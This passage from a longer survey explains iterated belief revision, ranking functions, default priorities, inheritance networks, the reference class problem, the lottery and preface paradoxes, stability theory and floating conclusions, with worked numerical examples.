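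Freund and Lehmann showed that this second postulate contradicts AGM if revision acts on belief sets alone. Learning a contradiction turns every belief set into the set of all sentences. Learning a trivial truth would then have to restore the original beliefs, but nothing would indicate what they were. Darwiche and Pearl solved this by revising an epistemic state instead of a belief set. According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), this state contains both the reasoner's beliefs and their current strategy for revising them.

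The four postulates still permit some strange results. Craig Boutilier proposed a rule that satisfies all four and changes the ranking as little as possible, by moving only the most plausible A-worlds to the top. Suppose we think that an animal is a bird, then see that it is red, and then hear from an expert that it is a mammal. Under this rule, we stop believing that it is red.

The second postulate can also discard too much. Suppose Anne and Bob normally stay away from parties. We hear that both came to one, and then that Anne didn't. The second report contradicts the first, so the postulate requires us to believe what we would have believed on hearing the second alone, namely that Bob stayed away too. We can avoid this by treating the first report as two pieces of information, one about each person, but then the result depends on how we divide up what we hear, as it did with maximum entropy.

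In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) call the approach the dominant one despite its known shortcomings. They prove that it conflicts with Rohit Parikh's principle that new information should not change beliefs unrelated to it. Researchers still apply the approach, most recently to machine learning in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025).

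Friedman and Halpern (2018) argue in *Belief Revision* that adding postulates is the wrong remedy, because we can't judge whether a postulate is reasonable until we have described the situation it is for, including what it means to believe something and how reliable new information is. Pollock had a related complaint, and his *Belief Revision* contrasts postulating general principles with deriving them from a more concrete theory of knowledge.

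### Ranking functions

In 1988, before Darwiche and Pearl's work, Wolfgang Spohn, in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, had proposed keeping a strength for each belief. A ranking function κ gives each world a number that measures how surprising it would be. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the rank of the least surprising world where it is true:

κ(A) = min {κ(w) : A is true in w}.

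We believe A if κ(¬A) is greater than 0, and κ(¬A) is the firmness of the belief. (Spohn allowed infinite ranks of a certain kind, but whole numbers are enough here.)

New information arrives with a firmness α. After we learn A, the new rank of a world w is

κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w,

κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α if A is false in w.

The rule shifts the ranks of all the A-worlds equally so that the best of them has rank 0, and shifts the ranks of the other worlds equally so that the best of them has rank α. Differences in rank within each group stay the same, so we can undo the change by applying the rule again with the original firmness. A plain ordering doesn't allow this because it doesn't record how far apart the worlds were.

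*Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) presents ranking theory as a solution to the problem of repeated revision. We can test it by adding numbers to Sophia's case. Suppose that rain on Wednesday has rank 1, a sunny Tuesday rank 2 and unreliable forecasts rank 3, and that these surprises are independent, so their ranks add in Spohn's theory. A forecast of rain for both days then also has rank 1, because the least surprising explanation is that Wednesday will be rainy. Sophia has two explanations for a sunny Tuesday.

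| Explanation | Rank before the forecast | Rank after learning of it with firmness α |
|---|---|---|
| She misheard, and forecasts are reliable | 2 | 2 + α |
| She heard correctly, and forecasts are unreliable | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

If α is less than 2, Sophia concludes that she misheard. If α is greater than 2, she concludes that forecasts are unreliable, and if it is exactly 2, she can't decide. This is sensible, but it depends on numbers that someone has to supply.

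### When the order of information matters

Suppose one friend tells us Anne came to the party and another tells us Bob did. The table gives the ranks of the four possibilities under Boutilier's rule and under Spohn's, with a firmness of 1 for each report.

| Rule and reports | Neither came | Only Anne | Only Bob | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Boutilier, Anne then Bob | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
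| Boutilier, Bob then Anne | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Spohn, in either order | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Boutilier's rule we believe only the latest report and reject the other, although the two are consistent. Nothing about the party justifies this, since we would have believed both reports if we had heard them together. Spohn held that information normally just accumulates, and that its order should then be irrelevant. (A similar requirement applies to the order of arguments in heuristic estimates.)

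Spohn accepted that order may matter when pieces of information conflict. If we hear that Anne came and then that she didn't, his rule leaves us believing the second report, because he chose to let α be the firmness of the belief after the report. If each report instead raised the rank of the worlds it contradicts by a fixed amount, the amounts would add up and order would never matter. A report that raised ranks by 3 would then outweigh a contrary one that raised them by 2, whichever came first.

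Order should also matter if the world changes between reports. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we know that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If we learn that the book is on the table, we conclude that the magazine isn't. If we instead learn that someone has since put a book on the table, we shouldn't draw that conclusion. Theorists call this second kind of change updating. The AGM postulates don't cover it because they assume that the world stays the same.

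### Recovery, closure and the newest information

The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, which requires that we regain all our original beliefs if we give up A and then add it back. Suppose we read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. We then learn that the book is a novel, and stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells us that she had a child. Under recovery, we again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, because our original beliefs implied "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and contraction keeps that sentence even after we have lost our only reason for it.

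A defender of AGM can reply that recovery makes no difference to revision. When we revise by A, the sentences that recovery preserves have the form "if not A, then B", and these follow from A anyway. Giving up recovery also has drawbacks. The most plausible alternative for belief sets, called severe withdrawal, doesn't allow unrelated beliefs to be independent. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal at least one of these changes would remove both beliefs.

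Recovery fails, as it should in Cleopatra's case, if we use a belief base, a set of basic beliefs that doesn't include all their consequences. A base also shows which beliefs are derived from others. Suppose two people both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. One holds the two beliefs independently, while the other infers Smith's vote from the belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, the first still expects Smith to vote for it and the second doesn't. AGM can represent this difference only by giving the two people different orderings.

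The requirement that belief sets contain all their consequences is also unrealistic, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Levi answered that a belief set represents what a person is committed to believing, much as Pollock distinguished warrant from justification. But on this interpretation, AGM can't represent how we withdraw conclusions by thinking further. For example, someone who knows that every second number is even is already committed to there being only one pair of neighboring primes, so AGM can't represent their noticing it later.

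The success postulate gives priority to the newest information. Friedman and Halpern object to this with the example of a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together, but probably won't abandon the belief after one experiment. Freund and Lehmann list the priority of new information among AGM's assumptions and grant that it isn't always the right policy. On this reading, AGM applies only once the scientist has accepted the new claim, and doesn't cover the decision to accept it.

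Other models include the decision whether to accept new information. In Makinson's screened revision, an agent rejects any information that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating as certain only what we observed, such as a sensor's reading, and leaving open whether the reading is correct. In *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, Spohn defends the original postulates by arguing that how people use language in context can explain many counterexamples.

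### Revising a number

The postulates do little to constrain how we revise numerical beliefs. Suppose we believe that an average is 0.25, and then learn that it is at least 0.3. We have to give up the old figure, but the postulates allow us to replace it with 0.3, with 100 or with no specific figure. A ranking of worlds could favor values close to the old one, but we would have to build that preference into the ranking.

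We can also estimate a quantity without believing that it has exactly the estimated value. The expected result of rolling a fair die is 3.5, although we are certain that the die won't show 3.5. Bayesians can represent this because they assign a probability to every possible result, and they revise these probabilities by conditioning on what they learn. If they learn that the die shows an even number, then 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/3, and the expected result rises to 4. The order in which they learn facts never affects the final probabilities, because conditioning on one fact and then another gives the same probabilities as conditioning on both together.

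In Bayesian conditioning, learning a proposition S reduces the probability of "not S" to zero. We can't condition on a proposition whose probability is zero, so we can never discover that S was a mistake. AGM is designed for this situation. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule lets experience raise the probability of S to, say, 0.99, so that later evidence can still lower it. Jeffrey's rule was a model for Spohn's theory. In 2023, Sven Ove Hansson combined the Bayesian and AGM approaches by treating full beliefs as propositions whose probability is either 1 or infinitesimally less than 1. When the new information is consistent, changes in these full beliefs satisfy the AGM postulates.

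None of this covers the earlier example of the tiny neural network, where the estimate of the average output fell from ¼ to 0 once someone compared the weights. The weights and the description of the inputs already implied that the average was 0, so a closed belief set containing those facts would have included that answer from the start, and a Bayesian certain of them would have given it a probability of 1.

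## Which default or reference class should win

All the accounts described so far can conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. They differ in where the preference for the narrower class comes from. In some it is a theorem, in others a separate rule, and in others the user has to supply it.

### Deriving the preference or supplying it

In system P the preference is a theorem with a one-step proof. We have penguin |~ bird and penguin |~ ¬flies, so cautious monotonicity gives

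penguin ∧ bird |~ ¬flies.

The same step can't turn bird |~ flies into penguin ∧ bird |~ flies, because that would require that birds are normally penguins. System Z gets the same result from the ranks it computes. The proof in probability theory is even shorter. Every penguin is a bird, so "penguin and bird" is the same class as "penguin", and P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies | penguin), regardless of P(flies | bird).

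Pollock's theory handles exceptions with a separate rule, subproperty defeat. In default logic and circumscription, the user has to write the exception into the rule that birds fly. Bacchus and colleagues point out that, as a result, adding one default in default logic can mean re-examining all the older ones.

Prioritised default logic resolves conflicts between defaults without rewriting them. The user ranks the defaults, and at each step we apply the highest-ranked one that can apply. If "penguins don't fly" ranks above "birds fly", we apply it first, and its conclusion blocks the other default, leaving only one extension.

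Explicit priorities don't settle every conflict. In an example from John Horty, a captain orders a soldier to turn the heating on, a major orders him to open the window, and a colonel orders that the window stay shut whenever the heating is on. The heating is off at first, so the colonel's order doesn't apply yet. If the soldier follows the highest-ranked order that applies at each step, he opens the window and then turns on the heating, which violates the colonel's order. If he instead turned on the heating and left the window shut, he would violate only the major's order. Theorists disagree about which result is correct.

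A user can rank defaults by criteria other than specificity. Lawyers prefer specific laws to general ones, but also later laws to earlier ones and constitutions to ordinary statutes. I think the role of specificity therefore depends on what a default is. If "birds fly" describes what is frequent or normal, its meaning should explain why "penguins don't fly" overrides it. If a default is an instruction, its rank depends on who issued it and why.

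### Inheritance networks

Researchers worked out many of the harder cases of specificity in inheritance networks, which are diagrams with arrows leading from individuals to classes and from classes to wider classes or properties. Each arrow means either "is normally" or "is normally not", and a path of arrows represents an argument.

Suppose elephants are normally grey, royal elephants are elephants but normally not grey, and Clyde is a royal elephant. The path from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "not grey" has two arrows, while the path that continues through "elephant" to "grey" has three. A program that follows the shortest path correctly concludes that Clyde is not grey. But if we add an arrow from Clyde straight to "elephant", which the other arrows already imply, both conclusions have two-arrow paths and the program can no longer choose between them.

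David Touretzky solved this problem in *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* (1986) by replacing length with what he called inferential distance. Class A is closer to Clyde than class B if a path from Clyde to B goes through A. "Royal elephant" is therefore closer than "elephant", even with the extra arrow. The path through the closer class then "preempts" the other.

Inferential distance still leaves several choices open. In *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), Touretzky, Horty and Thomason describe four disagreements among systems that all handle Clyde and Nixon acceptably. The systems differ on whether to reason sceptically or credulously, whether to build paths from the top or the bottom, what counts as a contradiction, and exactly when one path preempts another.

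The disagreement about preemption appears in a pair of networks with the same arrows and different labels.

| | Elephant network | Beer network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Clyde | George |
| Wide class | Elephants are normally grey | Men normally drink beer |
| Exceptional subclass | Royal elephants are normally not grey | Chaplains normally don't drink beer |
| Another subclass, with no rule of its own | African elephants | Marines |

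Clyde is now both a royal elephant and an African elephant. In Touretzky's 1986 system, "royal elephant" can't preempt the path through "African elephant" because it doesn't lie on that path, so Clyde's color is ambiguous. Erik Sandewall objected that African elephants are grey only because elephants are, and that royal elephants are an exception to that rule. He proposed a more permissive version, off-path preemption, under which Clyde isn't grey.

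Sandewall's answer seems right for Clyde. But his rule also implies that George, a marine chaplain, doesn't drink beer, and Touretzky and colleagues are less sure of that. They suggest that the most relevant missing fact is how many marines drink beer. Since the two networks have the same arrows, any rule based only on the arrows must treat Clyde and George alike. To get different answers, we have to use something we know about marines that isn't in the network.

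Sceptics also disagree with each other. Suppose pacifists are normally anti-military, football fans normally aren't, and Nixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a football fan. One kind of sceptic draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, so has no argument that he is anti-military, and concludes that he isn't because he is a football fan. Another kind reasons that Nixon might be a pacifist, and so leaves both questions open. *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson 1992) continues this work and examines problems that arise even in quite simple diagrams.

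### Narrow classes with little data

Statisticians face the same choice, called the reference class problem, when a person belongs to several classes with different rates. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with good figures, but it doesn't specify which figures are good enough. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, we know that between 70 and 80 percent of birds chirp, and that between 0 and 99 percent of magpies do. The magpie range rules out rates above 99 percent, so Reichenbach's rule seems to require using it, even though the bird range is far more useful and the two don't conflict.

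Henry Kyburg developed more detailed rules. As *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) summarizes his approach, each class has an interval of possible rates, and a narrower class is better unless its interval contains the broader class's interval. Suppose a 75-year-old diabetic needs an operation, and we want to know the risk of complications. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which are roughly the underlying rates that fit the sample.

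| Class | Patients | Complications | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had the operation | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 9.4–10.6% |
| Patients over 70 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 16–24% |
| Diabetics over 70 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7–65% |

The interval for patients over 70 conflicts with the one for everyone, so we use the interval for the narrower class. But the interval for diabetics over 70 contains the one for patients over 70, so it gives no evidence that diabetics over 70 have a different risk. Kyburg's rule therefore gives a risk of 16 to 24 percent. If the sample had included 100 diabetics over 70, of whom 30 had complications, their interval would have been 21 to 40 percent. Neither interval would then contain the other, so we would use the one for diabetics over 70.

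A small change in an interval can abruptly change which one the rule selects. If the interval for diabetics were 15 to 40 percent, we would ignore it and use 16 to 24 percent, but if it were 17 to 40 percent, we would adopt it.

Kyburg (2013), in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a paper first presented in 1988, adds two further rules. The Bayesian principle covers cases where we know how someone selected the individual. Suppose a room holds 100 balls, half of them black. Nine urns each contain four black balls and one white one, and a tenth contains the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. If someone picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the probability of black is

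0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55 ≈ 0.745,

and the figure of one half for the whole room is irrelevant. The supersample principle requires us to use all our observations when we generalize from a sample, and not just some of them. Kyburg thought that these rules were enough when our knowledge of the frequencies is exact. In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013), the preference for a subclass becomes a theorem about proportions of models, much as it is in the random-worlds method.

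A narrower reference class matches the patient more closely but usually contains fewer cases, so its estimates have more sampling error. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent for patients over 70 and 30 percent for diabetics over 70. If we use the wider class for a diabetic patient over 70, we are wrong by 10 percentage points, however many cases we collect. If we use a sample of n diabetics over 70, the typical error is √(0.3 × 0.7/n), which is about 14 points for 10 patients and 5 points for 100. The narrower class becomes more accurate at about 21 patients. But we can calculate this threshold only if we know the true difference between the classes, which we can't estimate reliably from a small sample.

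Many statisticians would combine the two classes. For example, we can represent the rate for patients over 70 by adding 20 imaginary diabetics, four of them with complications, to the real ones. If 3 of 10 real diabetics had complications, the estimate is (3 + 4)/(10 + 20) = 23 percent. If 30 of 100 did, it is (30 + 4)/(100 + 20) = 28 percent. The estimate moves smoothly toward the rate in the narrower class as data accumulate. The more similar we expect the two classes to be, the more imaginary patients we add. We might estimate how many to add from other subclasses, if we think diabetes is comparable to whatever defines them.

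Another approach, discussed in a University of Kent blog post, is Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal that courts choose between reference classes using methods for comparing statistical models, such as Akaike's information criterion. Under this criterion, a subgroup gets its own rate only if that improves the fit, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood, by more than 2. Giving diabetics their own rate improves the fit by about 0.6 if 10 of the 400 patients over 70 are diabetic, and by about 7.8 if 100 are, so we should separate them only in the second case. The method is consistent, but someone still has to think of dividing the patients by diabetes.

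### Whether any theory escapes

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every major theory of probability faces the reference class problem, not just frequentism. Frequentists need a class in which to count outcomes. The classical theory defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so someone must choose the cases. Logical probability depends on which statement of the evidence we use. A propensity belongs to a type of situation, and every event falls under many types.

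Subjectivists can avoid the reference class problem if they require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Hájek objects that such a theory gives almost no guidance about what to believe. If subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to choose a reference class too.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. Our patient then has no unconditional risk, only a risk given that she is over 70, a risk given that she is also diabetic, and so on. We no longer have to ask which figure is the true one, but we still have to decide which to act on. A Bayesian would condition on everything we know about her, but nobody has counted people exactly like her, so the Bayesian has to judge which of her characteristics matter when choosing a prior.

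Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the reference class problem for one individual from the problem of predicting for many people at once. They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the second problem but can't solve the first. For example, if two prediction methods disagree about a large group of patients, the outcomes in that group can show which method is further off.

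### Two classes that overlap

Preferring the more specific class doesn't help when neither class contains the other. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. We know that 15 percent of people with high cholesterol and 9 percent of heavy smokers get heart disease, but have no figure for people in both groups. Kyburg's system gives Fred's risk as the interval from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues object that we may still need to act when the evidence conflicts. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, acknowledge that such conflicts have been a problem for the system and propose a change that yields narrower intervals.

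Pollock proposed a formula, the Y-function, for combining the two figures. Suppose the probability of a disease is r given one positive test, s given another, and a in the population as a whole, which is called the base rate. Then the probability given both positive results is

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs].

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

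odds given both = (odds given the first × odds given the second) / base-rate odds.

We divide because r and s each already include the base rate, so multiplying their odds counts it twice.

In one of Pollock's examples, 10 percent of people have the disease, and either positive test raises the probability to 40 percent. The odds given both are (2/3 × 2/3)/(1/9) = 4, so the probability is 80 percent. (In another example, with r = 0.7, s = 0.75 and a = 0.6, he gives the answer as 0.875, but the formula gives about 0.82.)

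The formula assumes that the tests are independent among people who have the disease, and also among people who don't. We can check this with 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill. Suppose each test is positive for 600 of the ill and 900 of the healthy.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Proportion ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the first test | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Positive on both, if the assumption holds | 360 | 90 | 80% |
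| Positive on both, if the second test always repeats the first result | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Positive on both, if only the errors on healthy people repeat | 360 | 900 | 29% |

Pollock held that we may presume this kind of independence until we have a reason not to. But this presumption conflicts with the simpler one that the tests are independent in the whole population. Each test is positive for 15 percent of people, so under the simpler presumption 225 people would have two positive results, but the table has 450. Pollock gives precedence to the presumption behind the Y-function because it uses the additional information that both tests are related to the disease. He therefore applies specificity to presumptions of independence as well as to reference classes.

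The result also depends on the base rate. If we don't know it and assume it is one half, two positive tests give a probability of 31 percent, lower than either test gives alone. Pollock notes that Dempster's rule, a method for combining evidence, is equivalent to assuming a base rate of one half. The random-worlds method gives the same result under restrictive assumptions. But if we also specify the base rate and the sizes of both classes, maximizing entropy gives Pollock's formula.

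If 5 percent of people in general get heart disease, the Y-function gives Fred a risk of about 25 percent. With a base rate of one half, it would give less than 2 percent. Smoking and cholesterol are causes of heart disease, whereas test results are effects of being ill. Pollock's assumption is less natural for causes, because two causes that are independent in the whole population are usually not independent among people who have the disease. If the two factors multiply the risk by 3 and 1.8, Fred's risk is 27 percent. If they add 10 and 4 percentage points, it is 19 percent. Choosing between these figures requires medical knowledge of how the two causes interact, or a study of people who have both.

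The Y-function also helps explain the disagreement about George. Suppose 70 percent of men and 20 percent of chaplains drink beer. If marines drink at the same rate as other men, the marine odds and the base-rate odds cancel, and George has a 20 percent chance of being a beer drinker, like any other chaplain. This matches Sandewall's answer. George's chance passes 50 percent when about 90 percent of marines drink beer, and it reaches 84 percent when 98 percent of them do.

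If we had a count of beer drinkers among marine chaplains, we could use it to judge whether a marine chaplain probably drinks beer. Without one, we need the rate for marines and some idea of whether marines who become chaplains still drink like other marines. Touretzky and colleagues suspected that marines and chaplains might be "antithetical" groups, but we can't get that judgment from a rule for choosing between classes.

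## Accepting a conclusion or holding it to a degree

If marines drink beer at the same rate as other men, George the marine chaplain has a 20 percent chance of being a beer drinker. We can then conclude that he doesn't drink beer, or we can keep the probability and conclude nothing further. Default logic, circumscription and argumentation produce conclusions that we either accept or don't, while Bayesian reasoning and the random-worlds method produce probabilities.

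### The lottery and the preface

A simple way to get from probabilities to beliefs is to believe whatever is probable enough. In 1961 Henry Kyburg showed that this leads to trouble. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and consider three assumptions:

1. Threshold: we may believe any statement with a probability of at least 0.99.
2. Conjunction: if we may believe A and may believe B, we may believe "A and B".
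3. Consistency: we may not believe a contradiction.

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that probability meets the threshold for belief, we may believe of each ticket that it will lose. By conjunction, we may believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which contradicts our knowledge that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery causes the same problem.

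David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) has a similar form. An author believes every claim in a book, but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If the book makes 500 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. Under the threshold rule, the author may believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false.

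We could escape the lottery paradox by having no opinion about any ticket, but the same response to the preface paradox would be drastic, because we would have to give up beliefs that we hold only from reading. Pollock points out that he believed Alaska existed only because he had read about it. The argument also applies to the senses. If our color vision is 99.9 percent reliable, 10,000 independent judgments of color almost certainly include a mistake.

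Kyburg gave up conjunction. On his view, we may believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. With a threshold of 0.99, we can combine the beliefs about ten tickets, but not eleven. This fits the probabilities, but it means that before we deduce anything from several beliefs at once, we have to check whether their combination is still probable enough.

### Collective defeat

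Pollock gives up the threshold. In his statistical syllogism, a high probability is only a defeasible reason for belief. We have a reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose, but equally good reasons to believe that tickets 2 to 1,000 will lose. Since one ticket has to win, those 999 conclusions imply that ticket 1 will win. The arguments for and against ticket 1 are equally strong, and the same is true of every other ticket, so we can't accept any of the conclusions. Pollock calls this collective defeat. There are 1,000 preferred sets, each with a different winner, so no ticket loses in all of them.

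The conclusions about the tickets could also threaten our knowledge of the lottery. Suppose we know about the lottery only from a newspaper. If every ticket loses, the newspaper's description was wrong. But we expected each ticket to lose only because we trusted that description, so an argument that uses those losses to reject it defeats itself. Pollock's theory therefore keeps the newspaper report. Circumscription without priorities doesn't, because it requires only that something be abnormal, and that could be the newspaper.

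Pollock also argues directly against believing that a ticket will lose. He says that if we were justified in believing this, it would be irrational to buy the ticket at any price. But a one-dollar ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning a million dollars is well worth buying. This argument seems to prove too much, because most homeowners believe that their house won't burn down this year and are still right to insure it.

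For the preface, Pollock wants the opposite result, that all the author's claims survive, and he gets it from a difference in the probabilities. If 999 tickets lose, the remaining one is certain to win, but if 499 of the author's claims are true, the last is no more likely to be false than before. To argue against one claim, we would have to combine "the book contains a mistake" with "the other 499 claims are true". But given those 499 truths, the probability of a mistake anywhere in the book is only 1 percent, so we can no longer infer that the book contains one. Pollock calls this subproperty defeat.

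Pollock accepts the consequence that the author may believe the whole book is free of mistakes, even though books of that kind usually contain some. He even says the probability of a mistake in this book is then zero. I find this hard to accept, because the reasoning he applied to lottery tickets implies that the author should bet any amount that nobody will find a mistake.

### Probabilities near one, or no beliefs at all

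System P lets us conjoin conclusions. From A |~ B and A |~ C, cautious monotonicity gives A ∧ B |~ C, so A ∧ B |~ B ∧ C, and Cut then gives A |~ B ∧ C. If "ticket n will lose" were a default for every n, we could therefore derive a contradiction. But on Adams's reading, it must be possible for all the defaults to have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 at the same time. The 1,000 tickets' chances of winning add up to 1, so at least one ticket must have a chance of 1/1,000 or more, and the 1,000 statements can't all be defaults.

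This keeps the rule that we can accept the conjunction of any statements we accept, by excluding statements that are 99.9 percent probable, but most of the defaults we use are less reliable than that. When 1,000 premises each have an uncertainty of 1/1,000, Adams's bound allows the conclusion to have a probability of zero, and in the lottery the probability that all the tickets lose is zero.

A strict probabilist has no paradox to solve. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, and the probability that they all lose is 0. Likewise, the author can assign 0.99 to each claim and less than 0.01 to the whole book. But on this view we never believe anything uncertain outright, so we can't treat a question as settled and use the answer as a premise. We have to carry the probabilities and their dependencies on each other through every later step.

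### Stability theory

In the 2010s Hannes Leitgeb proposed a way to keep both probabilities and outright beliefs without giving up the rule that if we believe A and believe B, we can also believe "A and B". His stability theory starts from a set of possibilities S that together have a high probability, and lets us believe whatever is true in all of them. The rule holds because if A and B are each true throughout S, so is "A and B".

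The set S must also be stable, meaning it stays more probable than not whenever we learn something consistent with it. When there are finitely many possibilities, S is stable if each possibility in S is more probable than all those outside S put together.

Suppose the probability is 0.6 that Ann fed the cat, 0.3 that Bob did, and 0.1 that Carl did. The set {Ann, Bob} is stable because even Bob, its less likely member, is more likely than Carl, so we may believe that it wasn't Carl. If we learn that it wasn't Ann, the probability that it was Bob rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so Carl is still unlikely. The set {Ann} is also stable, so a bolder reasoner may believe that it was Ann.

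Stability theory also uses a threshold, which is the probability of S. Any statement true throughout S is at least that probable. A statement that is false in some possibility w in S has a probability of at most 1 − P(w), which is less than P(S) because P(w) is greater than 1 − P(S). The threshold therefore depends on the probabilities, whereas Kyburg's was fixed in advance.

Each ticket in the lottery has the same chance of winning. If S leaves out even one ticket, each remaining ticket is no more likely to win than those left out, so S isn't stable. We may therefore believe only that some ticket will win. But if we distinguish just two possibilities, "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", the second is stable by itself, and we may believe that ticket 1 will lose. What we may believe depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, much as maximum entropy depended on our vocabulary.

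The preface paradox is a harder case. If we distinguish every combination of true and false claims, the only stable set that excludes anything excludes only the possibility that all 500 claims are false. The author could then believe that at least one claim is true, but not any particular claim. To believe a particular claim, the author has to ignore most of the other distinctions.

Staffel (2016) considers two further constraints that philosophers have proposed: that it is irrational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, and that it is irrational to believe something outright on purely statistical evidence. Staffel argues that adding them leaves stability theory "explanatorily idle", and doubts that any theory can account for them without considering what beliefs are about. The second constraint would also rule out Pollock's statistical syllogism.

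### Long arguments

According to Pollock's weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step if nothing counts against it, so adding steps of the same strength doesn't weaken it. In probability theory, the risk of error accumulates with each uncertain step.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct. By the weakest-link principle, the whole argument also has a strength of 0.95. The probability that all the steps are correct depends on how they are related.

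| Relation between the steps | All 10 correct | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| If one fails, they all fail | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each has a 0.95 chance, given that the earlier ones are correct | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| No two ever fail together | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, we multiply, so ten steps give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. Independent steps meet this condition. The weakest-link figure matches the probability only in the first row, the most favorable case. (The conclusion may still be true if a step fails, so these figures are minimums for the conclusion itself.)

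Pollock thought the probabilities gave the wrong answer. With 100 independent premises at 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 37 percent. Yet an engineer designing a bridge will readily use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock inferred that if deduction takes us from justified beliefs to justified beliefs, a deductive argument can't be weaker than its weakest premise. He then extended the principle to defeasible steps. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, we can suppose P, infer Q, and conclude "if P, then Q" with the strength of that reason. We can then use such conditionals as premises, which makes the rest of the argument deductive.

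The engineer example is weaker than it looks. The bridge doesn't need 100 exactly correct measurements, because small errors partly cancel. If 100 lengths each have a typical independent error of 1 millimeter, the typical error in their total is 10 millimeters. Engineers then add a safety margin, so they are taking account of accumulating errors, as they should according to probability theory.

Pollock's degrees of justification also differ from probabilities in biased lotteries. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and nine other tickets share the rest equally. The argument that ticket 1 will win relies on every other ticket losing, and each has only about a 0.89 probability of losing. That argument is much weaker than our reason to think ticket 1 will lose, so we may believe that ticket 1 will lose. If 9,999 other tickets share the rest instead, each is very likely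 to lose, which strengthens the argument that ticket 1 will win. Pollock held that we are then less justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose. But its chance of winning is the same in both cases, so someone offered a bet on it should treat the two lotteries alike.

He also denied that separate arguments for the same conclusion combine to give it stronger support. If Brown and Smith both tell us that a president has been assassinated, the second report gives us better reason to believe it only if people who agree are usually right. In a community where people confirm each other's statements only when they are lying, a second report would make the first less credible.

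### Floating conclusions

The earlier conclusion that Nixon is a hawk or a dove is a floating conclusion, meaning that it holds in every extension but for conflicting reasons. Matthew Ginsberg argued similarly that Nixon must be politically extreme, since both hawks and doves are.

In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) argues that a sceptic may reject floating conclusions. In his main example, a man's parents are both about to die, and each has half a million dollars. He wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother, but their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, but their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and the man can't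 get any more information.

Each letter gives one extension, and he inherits half a million dollars in both. A sceptic who accepts whatever holds in every extension will pay the deposit. One who accepts only arguments that belong to every extension won't, because the two extensions share no argument for the inheritance. The grounded set doesn't support paying either. Horty thinks it is reasonable not to pay. Since at least one sibling is wrong, both may be, and then there will be no inheritance. Anyone who accepts the floating conclusion assumes that one of the extensions is correct, which a sceptic needn't do.

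Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that the example leaves out part of what we know. We normally assume that people tell the truth about their intentions, but parents who have told their children conflicting things undercut that assumption. More generally, when two witnesses contradict each other, we have a reason to doubt both. Once we add this undercutter, the conclusion about the inheritance no longer holds in every extension, so the example isn't a counterexample to accepting floating conclusions.

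Prakken also gives a case where we should accept a floating conclusion. Brygt Rykkje has a Norwegian name but was born in Holland. He is probably either Norwegian or Dutch, and both peoples tend to like ice skating. The conflict about his nationality doesn't cast doubt on the statistics, so we can conclude that he likes ice skating.

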